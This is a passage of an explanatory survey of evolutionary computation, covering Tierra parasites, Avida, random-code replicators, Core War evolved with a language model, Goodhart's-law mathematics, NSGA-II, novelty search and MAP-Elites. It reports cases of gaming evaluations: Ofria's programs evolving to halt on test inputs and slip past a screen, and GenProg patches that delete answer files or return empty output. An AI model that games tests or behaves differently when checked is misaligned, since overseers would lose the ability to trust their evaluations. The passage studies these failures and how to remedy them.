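A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. A mutation in instruction 42 changes 1100 to 1110. The program then measures its length only as far as instruction 45, so its child has 45 instructions and no copying routine. The child can't reproduce on its own, but Tierra lets programs read and run each other's code, though not write over it. When the child calls the missing routine, the machine finds the pattern 1100 in a neighbour, if one is near enough, and the child copies itself with the neighbour's code.

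Ray typically saw parasites within the first few million steps. Over about a billion steps, a whole series of types appeared:

| Length | Type | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Uses its own copying routine |
| 45 | Parasite | Runs the copying routine of a neighbour |
| 79 | Resistant host | Uses its own routine; the 45s die out around it |
| 51 | New parasite | Persists among the resistant 79s |
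| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Takes over the processors of parasites that run its code |
| 61 | Social program | Copies itself only next to a similar program |
| 27 | Cheater | Takes over processors that pass between social programs |

The hyper-parasite differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine continues, instead of returning control to the parasite, into code that measures the hyper-parasite and stores its location and length in the parasite's processor. From then on, that processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction. The surviving programs were then so alike that a program could use its neighbour's code to return control to it, which allowed the social programs to become shorter. It also allowed cheaters to intercept control as it passed between programs.

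In Tierra, whether a particular length or routine helps a program reproduce depends on which other programs are present. When all programs get equal turns, the 45-instruction parasite outbreeds the ancestor where ancestors are common, because it has less to copy. Once ancestors become scarce, the parasite's calls to their copying routine fail, the errors move it up the reaper's queue, and the ancestors recover. Ray found that the two populations rise and fall in cycles, like predators and prey. In another test, he switched mutation off and let hosts of 20 different lengths compete for 30 million steps, after which eight lengths remained. When he repeated the test with a parasite present, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

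Ray built reproduction into Tierra by writing an ancestor that copies itself, but he didn't set persistence as an objective. The parasitism, resistance and cheating that emerged are survival-like behaviours, but usually a lineage persists rather than a single program. When the memory first fills up, most programs copy themselves once before the reaper deletes them, and random bit flips would eventually ruin any program that lasted.

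Selection didn't reliably preserve the population either. Two of Ray's communities died out after long runs. Their programs had grown about tenfold in length while the error rate per instruction stayed the same, and Ray thinks few could still copy themselves accurately. Longer programs had spread because they left more copies than their rivals, regardless of the later effect on the whole community.

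### Avida and the rewards its experimenters chose

Avida, a later system, also has self-copying programs, but experimenters can reward them for useful work. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to study how complicated abilities evolve. They filled a grid with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor of 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of being miscopied, and each copied program had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. A new program replaced its parent or one of the parent's eight neighbours, chosen at random.

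Programs received processor time in proportion to their length, and performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings multiplied that time. The language's only logical instruction was nand, which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else. A function that needs n nand operations multiplied processor time by 2ⁿ, so the simplest functions earned a factor of 2. The hardest, EQU, which outputs 1 wherever two strings agree, needs five operations and earned a factor of 32. The factors multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions received 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none.

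EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and it evolved in none of them, although these populations produced more distinct programs on average. The simpler functions served as steps toward EQU, but no particular one was necessary. When the researchers withheld the reward for one or two simpler functions, in 36 combinations, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations.

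In the population the researchers analysed most closely, EQU depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, yet it appeared through a single mutation. The mutation just before it had destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever carried that damaged version, so the lineage could easily have died out there. When they reversed the harmful mutation in the program that first performed EQU, EQU disappeared too, which showed that the mutation had become essential.

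Avida therefore mixes two kinds of fitness. A program's expected rate of reproduction is its copying efficiency multiplied by its rewards. Efficiency is emergent, as in Tierra, because the programs do their own copying and nobody specifies what an efficient program looks like. The rewards are for objectives that people chose. Computing EQU helps a program copy itself only if people reward it. Without that reward, 20 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU would have been harmful, because they damaged other functions or slowed copying. Persistence was not among the rewarded tasks, but the experimenters had set up the rewards so that programs performing those tasks would leave more descendants.

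### Ofria's organisms

Charles Ofria, one of Lenski's co-authors, was studying how self-copying programs evolve to cope with high mutation rates. In his system, programs that performed tasks could run and reproduce faster. To separate that advantage from robustness against harmful mutations, he tried to stop the programs from getting faster, but at first he failed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, includes the case.

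So Ofria added a screen. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. He expected this to stop replication rates from rising. They stayed constant at first, but then started to climb again.

This happened because he gave the programs the same inputs in every test, while inputs in the main environment varied. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs. They appeared not to reproduce, so the screen let them through, and in the main environment they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

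Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, because the inputs no longer distinguished the test from the main environment, but replication rates continued to rise. Programs now performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, depending on their random inputs. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow in the test and so passing. Since the system tested a program only when a mutation occurred, exact copies of a mutant that had passed could reproduce without being tested again.

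The remedy that finally worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted, during the run, any program that would otherwise have reproduced faster than its ancestors. Programs then no longer benefited from behaving differently in a separate test.

These programs can evolve to behave as though they were hiding their abilities without intending to. Suppose mutations produce a thousand faster programs, and 999 of them are fast everywhere. The screen deletes those 999. The remaining one contains a faulty condition that happens to halt it on the test inputs. In an ordinary environment this fault would be useless or slightly harmful, but here it is the only reason the program survives, and its descendants inherit both the fault and the speed. Over many generations, this screening produces a population that seems to be evading Ofria, although no program needs to represent him,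 the screen or the test. The case figures in the 2026 dispute over breeding and uncontrolled evolution in AI.

His first repair supports this reading. A program that aimed to pass the screen, and was able to pursue that aim, might have looked for another way as soon as the inputs changed. These programs had only a fixed response to particular inputs. Once that response became useless, a new one had to spread through mutation and selection. The programs' behaviour helped them survive the screen against the experimenter's wishes, but it is not evidence that they had survival as a goal. The case shows that a screen can select for programs that pass it without having the property it was meant to ensure, though a single anecdote cannot show how often this happens.

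### Replicators from random code

Ray and Lenski's group each began with a hand-written program that copied itself, but self-copying programs can also arise without one. Koza noticed that random search among Lisp programs can find them, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues investigated how they arise in a population of random programs that modify one another.

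Their main experiment uses 131,072 tapes of 64 random bytes each. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, such as moving a pointer, repeating a loop or copying a byte. Most of the rest do nothing. In each round, or epoch, the system joins tapes in random pairs, runs each pair as one program, and separates the two halves again. Because code and data share the tape, a program can overwrite itself or its partner. The system never creates or deletes tapes, so a program can multiply only by turning other tapes into copies of itself.

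The researchers detect this without knowing what a replicator will look like. They calculate the entropy of the whole population, which measures how evenly it uses the different byte values, and subtract its compressed size in bits per byte. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits and can't be compressed, so the difference is about zero. If every tape were a copy of one tape with 64 different bytes, the entropy would be 6 bits and the compressed size almost nothing, so the difference would be nearly 6. A sudden rise therefore shows that copies are taking over.

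This happened in about 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. One replicator that appeared has a loop that copies its instructions in reverse order, but the copy is correct because the program reads the same forwards and backwards.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether the replicators were already present in the random starting tapes. They stopped 1,000 other runs after 128 epochs, and copies had taken over in only three. A replicator can spread in that time, since a hand-written one that they planted took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. Often, code on the tape it is paired with destroys the first replicator before it can multiply. If the replicator survives, copies itself whenever it is first in a pair and is unharmed when it is second, its numbers grow by half per epoch at first, and it fills half of the 131,072 tapes in about 30 epochs.

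Random mutation wasn't necessary either. Takeovers were about as frequent without it, and they occurred in roughly half the runs when the pairings were also fixed in advance. The researchers conclude that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

Whether replicators arise depends on the programming language. In a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the researchers saw none arise after billions of executions, although a replicator they wrote spread easily. Their shortest one was 60 bytes long. A modified SUBLEQ allowed one of 25 bytes, but still none arose. The length of the shortest replicator is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the researchers have no general theory of which languages produce replicators.

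This is the clearest example here of persistence as an emergent outcome. Nobody scored the tapes or wrote a program that copies itself. But the experimenters provided a copy instruction and let programs overwrite their partners. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that they also kept the interpreter, the code that executes the tapes, out of the tapes' reach. Under those rules, a pattern that turns other tapes into copies of itself becomes common because it produces more copies than other patterns do.

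### Core War with survival as the score

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated memory, typically of 8,000 cells. The last warrior running wins. A warrior can overwrite an opponent's code with an instruction that stops whatever executes it, search memory for opponents, or copy itself to several places. Ray thought that such programs were "capable of self-replication, but fortunately, not evolution". One obstacle is the size of Core War's language. By his count, some versions have about 10¹¹ distinct instructions, including the numbers attached to them, while Tierra has 32. A random change to a Core War program is therefore far less likely to be useful.

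Several groups later evolved warriors by genetic programming, mostly in smaller memories. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, replaced random mutation with a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which they instructed to modify a warrior's code in ways that might improve it. In each round their system evolves a warrior against all the winners of earlier rounds. The opposition therefore keeps changing, as it does in Tierra, but the rule for scoring a battle stays the same:

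fitness of warrior i = Σ_τ (N/T) · A_i(τ) / Σ_j A_j(τ)

In a fight between N warriors over T time steps, the warriors still running at each step share N/T points equally. If two warriors fight and one stops a quarter of the way through, each earns 0.25 points for that quarter. The survivor then collects the remaining 1.5 points alone and finishes with 1.75. If both had lasted to the end, each would have had 1. The rule rewards both staying alive and outliving the others.

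Persistence is the set objective here, so it's no surprise that selection produced warriors that are hard to stop. In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together the specialists beat 89% of them, but on average a single specialist beat or tied with only 28%. Warriors from the multi-round version became more general over the rounds, and one defeated 80% of the human-written warriors in a test. Across 96 independent runs, the warriors also became more alike in how they performed against the same opponents, although their code did not. The researchers describe this convergence as weak and visible only when they pool many runs.

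The warriors did evolve ways to stay alive. Those that started many parallel processes scored best, presumably because an opponent has to stop every one of them, and one evolved warrior both copied itself around memory and bombed its opponent. Unlike in Tierra, these copies last only as long as the battle, and a warrior has descendants in the next generation only if the researchers' program selects it and passes its code to the language model.

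## When the fitness function rewards the wrong thing, 1994 to 2020

In Core War the score measures exactly what the researchers want, because a warrior that outlives its opponents has won. Most engineers cannot measure their goal so directly. They want a walking robot or a working program, but they score something easier to compute, such as distance covered or tests passed. Some candidates then score well in ways the designer did not intend, which researchers call specification gaming.

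Many of the known examples come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which also contains Ofria's story. The organisers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Only some of these are failures; others are legitimate solutions that nobody expected. The collection gives no failure rate, because nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. From experience, the organisers think the field's most common surprise is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select, and they suggest a survey to check. The collection could make failures look more common than they are, because the organisers picked striking stories, or less common, because researchers usually repair a faulty fitness function and publish only the experiment that finally worked.

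### Falling creatures, empty outputs and a force of zero

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling the joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and scored each one on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, which a fall turns into speed without legs or coordination. Some creatures somersaulted to keep moving. Sims then let each creature collapse before he started measuring, and later runs produced creatures that crawled, shuffled and hopped.

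Peter Krčah, who built on Sims's work, wanted to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but also some motionless towers, which scored well just by being tall. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. Some creatures now seemed to jump almost ten times as well. When Krčah watched them, he saw a creature made of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air and earned a high score without a real jump.

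GenProg is a genetic programming system that repairs faulty software. It mutates the program and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a talk by one of GenProg's developers, lists some of the results:

- For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked that the output was in order. GenProg's repair always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.
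- A web server had a security hole in the function that receives data from users. With five tests of normal behaviour, GenProg removed the whole function. A sixth test led to a good repair.
- In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file and output nothing, and the comparison gave it full marks.

The developers responded by adding tests or by forbidding certain actions.

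In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier. He scored it on stopping the plane efficiently with little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. The simulator could not store very large forces, and any force above its limit rolled over to zero, so the winning controllers scored well by braking violently. Feldt later proposed using evolution to find bugs in software.

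### Why a stronger search makes it worse

Someone who tried a handful of random designs would probably never come across these loopholes. An evolutionary algorithm finds them because it keeps high scorers, and a high score may come from a good candidate or from a large error in the score. A simple model separates the two. Let

S = V + E,

where S is a candidate's score, V its true value to the engineer and E the error. Suppose that V and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The best of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the best of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Since V and E have the same distribution, they contribute equally to the winning score on average. The winner's true value is therefore only about 2.3, and the other 2.3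 is error.

The table shows the effect of a stronger search. In the last column, the error is heavy-tailed instead of normal, so extreme values are much more common.

| Candidates scored | Winner's mean score, normal error | Winner's mean true value, normal error | Winner's mean true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

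When the error is normally distributed, a stronger search still finds better candidates, but the winner's score overstates its value by more. An engineer who knows the distributions of value and error can correct for this by halving the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of shortfall regressional and says it seems the easiest to beat, although the necessary calculation is often infeasible. Halving every score also doesn't change which candidate wins.

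In the last column, the size of the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1, and the error is equally likely to be positive or negative. Among 1,000 candidates, an average of 500/x² have a positive error above x. On average, 1.25 candidates have an error above 20, whereas the best true value is likely to be a little over 3. The winner is therefore almost always the candidate with the largest error, and its true value is close to that of a candidate picked at random. Its score is typically about 27. With ten candidates, extreme errors are rarer and selection still helps somewhat, so in this example the engineer does better with ten candidates than with a million.

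Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. Suppose the engineer accepts only candidates that score at least t, and keeps raising t. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

E[V | V + E ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞,

so extreme selection ends up no better than none. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, as the normal distribution has, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

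*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how well a measure still predicts the goal among the top scorers. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If the measure's error is normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal fades very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation can become negative, so that a higher score predicts a worse candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even when the overall correlation is 0.99, it can be counterproductive to select more strictly than the top 14%, and picking the best of a thousand candidates means selecting the top 0.1%.

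When Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from reward models, the learned scoring functions used in training language models, most of the distributions looked light-tailed. But a faulty evaluator can easily produce something similar to a heavy tail, because the fault barely affects most candidates' scores and changes a few enormously.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop it in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and find that dependence does not change the kind of effect when both goal and error have light tails. For a heavy-tailed error, they give an example where over-optimisation does occur. Dependence can also make the outcome much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has its heaviest tail among the worst candidates, and the true value of the selected candidates falls without limit.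 Feldt's simulator had a fault of this type. Under independence, a controller that won through error would be about average in true value, but his controllers got a perfect score only by applying a dangerous force.

The model also leaves out inheritance. If the error comes from a trait such as a tall body, the offspring inherit the error, and scoring the candidate again doesn't help because it will fall over again. Scoring again does help if the error is random noise. In the normal example, the winner's score would drop from 4.6 to 2.3 on average.

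### Remedies for a faulty fitness function

Constraints rule out known loopholes, as Sims's settling period did. A team that evolved lens systems also needed a constraint. Their best design performed twice as well as two published families of designs, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. Constraints work only against failures that someone has imagined, and nobody had thought to exclude such a lens because no expert would have considered one. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own energy model as the fitness function. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists patched the model, the next result violated a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration. Constraints can also have loopholes. After GenProg's developers limited how much processor time a program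 could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

Varied tests make it harder to score well by accident or through a quirk of one test. In an experiment on learning, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune presented simulated agents with food and poison in strict alternation. Networks evolved that ignored nearly all their inputs and alternated between eating and not eating. Randomising the order fixed the problem. In the normal model, averaging four tests with independent errors raises the true value of the top scorer among 1,000 from 2.3 to 2.9. With the heavy-tailed error, it rises only from 0.12 to roughly 0.25, because one huge error can still dominate the average. More tests do not help when they all have the same gap. A thousand lists to sort would not have exposed the empty output if each test checked only the order.

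Held-out tests, which play no part in selection, give an independent estimate of how good the winner is. The estimate is no longer independent once engineers use those tests to choose among many winners, because the tests then play a part in selection. Held-out tests are also incomplete. In their retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), GenProg's developers Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues point out that one can always construct a program that passes a partial set of tests but fails the full, unwritten specification. Weimer recommends checking, before the search starts, whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass the tests. This check would have caught the empty list, but not the removal of a function that no test used.

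Better simulators remove false physics. Sims first calculated motion with a simple method that accumulated errors at high speed, so some swimming creatures gained free energy by twitching small body parts. A later system by Nick Cheney and colleagues saved computation by using longer time steps for creatures with few cells. Tiny creatures evolved that sank into the ground between steps and moved along when the simulator pushed them back out. Cheney's team increased the damping, set a minimum body size and changed the time steps. Using an existing simulator doesn't avoid the problem. Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system with an off-the-shelf physics engine, and their paper *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* reports deficiencies in such engines.

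But accurate physics would not have stopped Sims's creatures from falling over, because falling obeys the laws of physics. Testing in the real world doesn't fully solve the problem either. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to tell two signals apart. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but it relied on the lab's temperature and on peculiarities of that chip.

Finally, people can inspect the winners, using knowledge that nobody wrote into the fitness function. Inspection has the best record in the collection. Krčah spotted the toppling poles by watching them, and the researchers who saw perfect scores after the answer files disappeared found the cause by reading the programs. When an algorithm inferred underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions, an expert rejected its high-scoring layouts on sight. However, this record overstates how well inspection works,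 because the collection can include only failures that somebody noticed. Inspection comes late, covers a few candidates and works poorly on faults that appear only in rare conditions. A bad candidate can also mislead the inspector. Le Goues and colleagues cite evidence that developers are less likely to fix a bug when given a patch that merely fits the tests, though this harm is smaller than the benefit of a correct patch.

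An engineer does best to combine these methods, because they miss different failures. Held-out tests can cover thousands of situations that no one has time to watch, but a person can see after watching one creature for ten seconds that it isn't jumping.

### Gaming a score is not wanting to survive

In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, a web page about the project, Sims refers to outtakes with "unexpected methods of cheating". The creatures could not have cheated knowingly, because their networks received joint angles, surface contacts and the direction of a light, but not the score or the rule behind it. Falling creatures became common because Sims's program copied fast creatures, and falling made them fast.

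In each case, people failed to specify what they wanted in the fitness function, the only specification that affects selection. Sims rewarded speed when he wanted speed produced by the creature's own movements. The sorting tests checked that the list was in order, but the testers also wanted it to contain the original numbers. Feldt's stated aim was sensible, but his simulator calculated something else, and the algorithm used that result for selection. Evaluators for programs written by language models have similar gaps.

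The same result can be a failure for one purpose and acceptable for another. Le Goues and colleagues describe a GenProg patch that closed a security hole in PHP, a language for web pages, but disabled single-character replacement in text. The patch made no statistically significant difference to the output on 12,000 past requests. It might be acceptable to an operator trying to stop an attack, but not to a programmer who needs the disabled function.

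None of these cases by itself shows a survival goal. The program that deleted the answer file also gave full marks to the other candidates, so it gained no lasting advantage. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a network to play the Atari game Q*bert for points. The network repeatedly lured an enemy off the edge of the platform and jumped off with it. Because of a bug, the game awarded points for the enemy and didn't deduct a life. If the game had deducted one, selection would probably have favoured staying on the platform. Points alone can explain the behaviour in either version, and the researchers did not test whether the network would give up points to stay in the game.

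Bloat, the tendency of evolved programs to grow without getting better, comes closer to self-preservation. Much of the extra code could be deleted without changing what the program does, but it helps the lineage persist. If nine tenths of a program is junk, a single random edit has only a one in ten chance of hitting working code, so a good program is more likely to have equally good offspring. When researchers let the mutation rate evolve in a related experiment, it fell to zero. This protected the current programs but prevented later improvement. Resistance to change spread, though no fitness function explicitly rewarded it, because most random changes are harmful and programs that avoided them left more working descendants. Like the bit strings in OneMax, however, the junk code has no behaviour.

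## Selecting for more than one score, 1986 to 2023

Sims and GenProg's developers kept a single score and repaired it each time evolution exposed a fault. Other researchers changed the selection criterion by letting people choose the parents, comparing candidates on several scores at once, rewarding new behaviour, or keeping the best candidate of each kind. Each method frees the engineer from some decisions but makes others more important.

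### People as the evaluator

Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, from his book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), are branching line drawings that a program generates from nine whole numbers. The program shows a parent and several children, each differing from it by one step in one number, and the user chooses which child becomes the next parent. This method, called interactive evolution, suits goals that people can recognise but can't write as a formula, such as a picture that looks good.

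*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website where many people breed pictures together. A small neural network computes each picture point by point. Users pick the pictures they like, the program mutates and recombines the networks behind them, and users can publish the results for others to breed further. Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* reports almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users in seven years.

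The main limit is that one user can make only so many evaluations before becoming tired or bored, as Lehman and Miikkulainen point out in *Boosting Interactive Evolution Using Human Computation*. If a screen shows 15 pictures and the user stays for 20 generations, the program gets 300 evaluations, whereas many automatic runs use tens of thousands. The population also has to fit on the screen. If the user picks a single parent, the whole next generation descends from it, so it takes over the population faster than it would even with tournaments of seven.

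Picbreeder eases both limits because each user needs to add only a few generations to someone else's work, and published pictures remain available as starting points. Lehman and Miikkulainen suggest paying people for judgements through online markets for small tasks. A program could also learn to predict a user's choices, but evolution could then exploit the program's errors, as it can with other automatic evaluators.

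In interactive evolution, the user's choices replace the engineer's fitness function, but the engineer still chooses the representation and the mutations. The user can change goals at any time. On Picbreeder, Stanley once evolved a car from another user's picture of an alien face, after the eyes moved down and began to look like wheels. A program that scored pictures on their likeness to a car would probably have discarded the face. Woolley and Stanley cite Picbreeder when they ask whether setting an objective in advance "is exacting a subtle price".

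### Pareto dominance and NSGA-II

Engineers often have two goals they can measure but no obvious way to combine them. A penalty for size, like the one Fogel and Fogel used, sets the trade-off before the search begins. The next table compares eight hypothetical neural networks by accuracy and number of connections, where fewer connections are better.

| Network | Accuracy | Connections | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
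| A | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| B | 85% | 30 | 1 |
| C | 86% | 40 | 1 |
| D | 90% | 60 | 1 |
| E | 95% | 110 | 1 |
| F | 80% | 40 | 2 |
| G | 88% | 70 | 2 |
| H | 78% | 50 | 3 |

If the combined score subtracts 0.05 percentage points of accuracy for each connection, E scores highest. With a penalty of 0.15 points, D scores highest, and with 0.2 points, B does. C never scores highest, because it beats B only if the penalty is below 0.1 points and beats D only if the penalty is above 0.2.

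Pareto dominance compares candidates without an exchange rate between scores. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. B dominates F because it is more accurate and smaller. Neither B nor D dominates the other, because B is smaller and D is more accurate. The first front contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. Removing these candidates and repeating the comparison gives the second front, and so on.

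Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, turned this into NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm. Suppose the table contains four parents and four offspring, and the next population has room for four. The program selects from parents and offspring together, which makes the algorithm elitist, and fills the places front by front. Here the first front has five members, so the program must drop one.

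The program decides by crowding distance. For each score, it takes the gap between a candidate's two neighbours on the front and divides it by the full range of that score. It then adds the results. The two ends of the front always stay. The other three networks get:

- B: (86 − 70)/25 + (40 − 10)/100 = 0.94
- C: (90 − 85)/25 + (60 − 30)/100 = 0.50
- D: (95 − 86)/25 + (110 − 40)/100 = 1.06

C has the closest neighbours, so the program drops it and keeps A, B, D and E. Deb and colleagues wanted to address three complaints about earlier methods of this kind, including one of their own. Those methods sorted slowly, lacked elitism and made the engineer set a parameter for how close together candidates could be.

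With NSGA-II, people no longer need to set a penalty for each connection before the run. They still have to choose the scores and, after the run, pick one network from the front. *Multiobjective Optimization Using Nondominated Sorting in Genetic Algorithms* (1994), which introduced NSGA-II's predecessor, notes that a solution's suitability depends partly on the designer's choice.

The method becomes less effective as the number of scores grows. If the scores are independent and random, the chance that one of two candidates dominates the other is 50% with two scores but only about 0.2% with ten. Nearly every candidate then belongs to the first front, and selection depends almost entirely on crowding distance. Adding scores also doesn't prevent specification gaming. When program length is one of the scores, no program can dominate an empty one, because none is shorter. NSGA-II would also keep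 the empty program because it is at one end of the front.

### Novelty search

All these methods still reward some form of progress. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) removed progress from selection to address deceptive problems, where candidates that score better lead the search away from the solution. In a maze, for example, a dead end may stop just short of the goal, while the correct route starts by moving away from it.

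Their algorithm, novelty search, needs a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises what a candidate did. It replaces the fitness score with the average distance to the k most similar behaviours so far:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μ_i), for i = 1, ..., k

Here μ_i is the i-th nearest neighbour of x among the current population and an archive of past candidates. The program selects and mutates as usual, favouring high values of ρ. Any candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold enters the archive, which records where the search has been. The program stops when a candidate happens to meet the goal.

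Suppose the behaviour is a robot's final position in a corridor, k is 2, and earlier robots ended at 1, 2, 4 and 10 metres. A robot that ends at 3 metres scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and one that ends at 16 metres scores (6 + 12)/2 = 9. Once several robots have ended near 16 metres, another that ends there scores close to zero.

Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes. Six sensors measured the distance to obstacles and four showed the direction of the goal. One version of the algorithm scored robots on how close to the goal they finished. A second scored them on novelty, using their final position as the behaviour descriptor, and a third assigned scores at random. All three versions otherwise used the same settings, and each ran 40 times per maze.

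| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the closeness score about 56,000. In the hard maze, novelty search took about 35,000 when it succeeded, while the closeness score was no more useful than random numbers. The paper gives three successes for the closeness score in the hard maze, but four in a later passage.

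These are large differences, but Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive, with dead ends near the goal. The results show that an objective can mislead a search badly, but not how often real objectives do. Lehman and Stanley also say that novelty search doesn't solve every problem.

Critics object that novelty search fails when the space of possible behaviours is very large, because a candidate can always find something new and useless to do. Lehman and Stanley found an example when they removed two outer walls of the hard maze, which let robots wander off into empty space. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and selecting by the closeness score solved it in 2 of 100, which is not significantly different. *BR-NS* (2021) adds that distances to nearest neighbours become less meaningful in high-dimensional spaces, and that an archive of the wrong size can let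 the search cycle through old behaviours.

Other tests by Lehman and Stanley suggest that the main problem is how much irrelevant novelty is easy to reach, rather than the number of dimensions. When they recorded the robot's position 200 times during each trial, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers, performance in the enclosed hard maze did not drop significantly. The descriptor for the maze without outer walls had only two numbers. Walls rule out most paths, and Lehman and Stanley suggest that starting with small networks also helped, because erratic behaviour generally requires larger ones. With the archive limited to 250 entries, the program still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. But these tests used a single maze, and long descriptors or small archives may hurt performance on other tasks.

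A descriptor can also leave out too much. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. That descriptor doesn't distinguish a robot stuck in a dead end from one equally far from the goal on the correct route. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, argue that a descriptor should treat two candidates as alike if their descendants have similar chances of reaching high fitness. Nobody can compute those chances for a realistic problem, so engineers must rely on judgement. Kistemaker and Whiteson say engineers need to know which features of behaviour affect fitness, but not how those features affect it.

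Engineers who use novelty search still have to specify what matters. They don't measure progress, but they choose the descriptor and the distance measure and decide what counts as a solution. Final position worked well as the descriptor in the maze because the task was to reach a position.

Novelty search also changes whether selection favours survival-like behaviour. Lehman and Stanley describe two-legged robots that at first score as novel by falling over in different ways. Selection favours staying upright only after the robots have used up the easy ways to fall. Balance then spreads because robots that keep it can reach new places, which counts as new behaviour.

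### MAP-Elites

Novelty search can fill its archive with poor candidates, since it ignores quality. Quality-diversity algorithms look for candidates that are both good and different. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe one called MAP-Elites. The engineer chooses a performance score and a few descriptors, and divides the range of each descriptor into intervals, which produces a grid of cells. The program then works as follows:

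1. Generate some random candidates, and measure the performance and descriptors of each.
2. Put each candidate in the cell that matches its descriptors. If several belong in the same cell, keep only the best.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random, and make a mutated copy of its occupant (or cross it with another).
4. Measure the child. Store it if its cell is empty or if it outperforms the current occupant, which the program then discards.
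5. Repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

For example, suppose that an engineer wants fast robots of three heights and two weights. The first seven robots, with invented speeds, might be:

| Robot | Origin | Height | Weight | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | Short | Light | 3 | Enters an empty cell |
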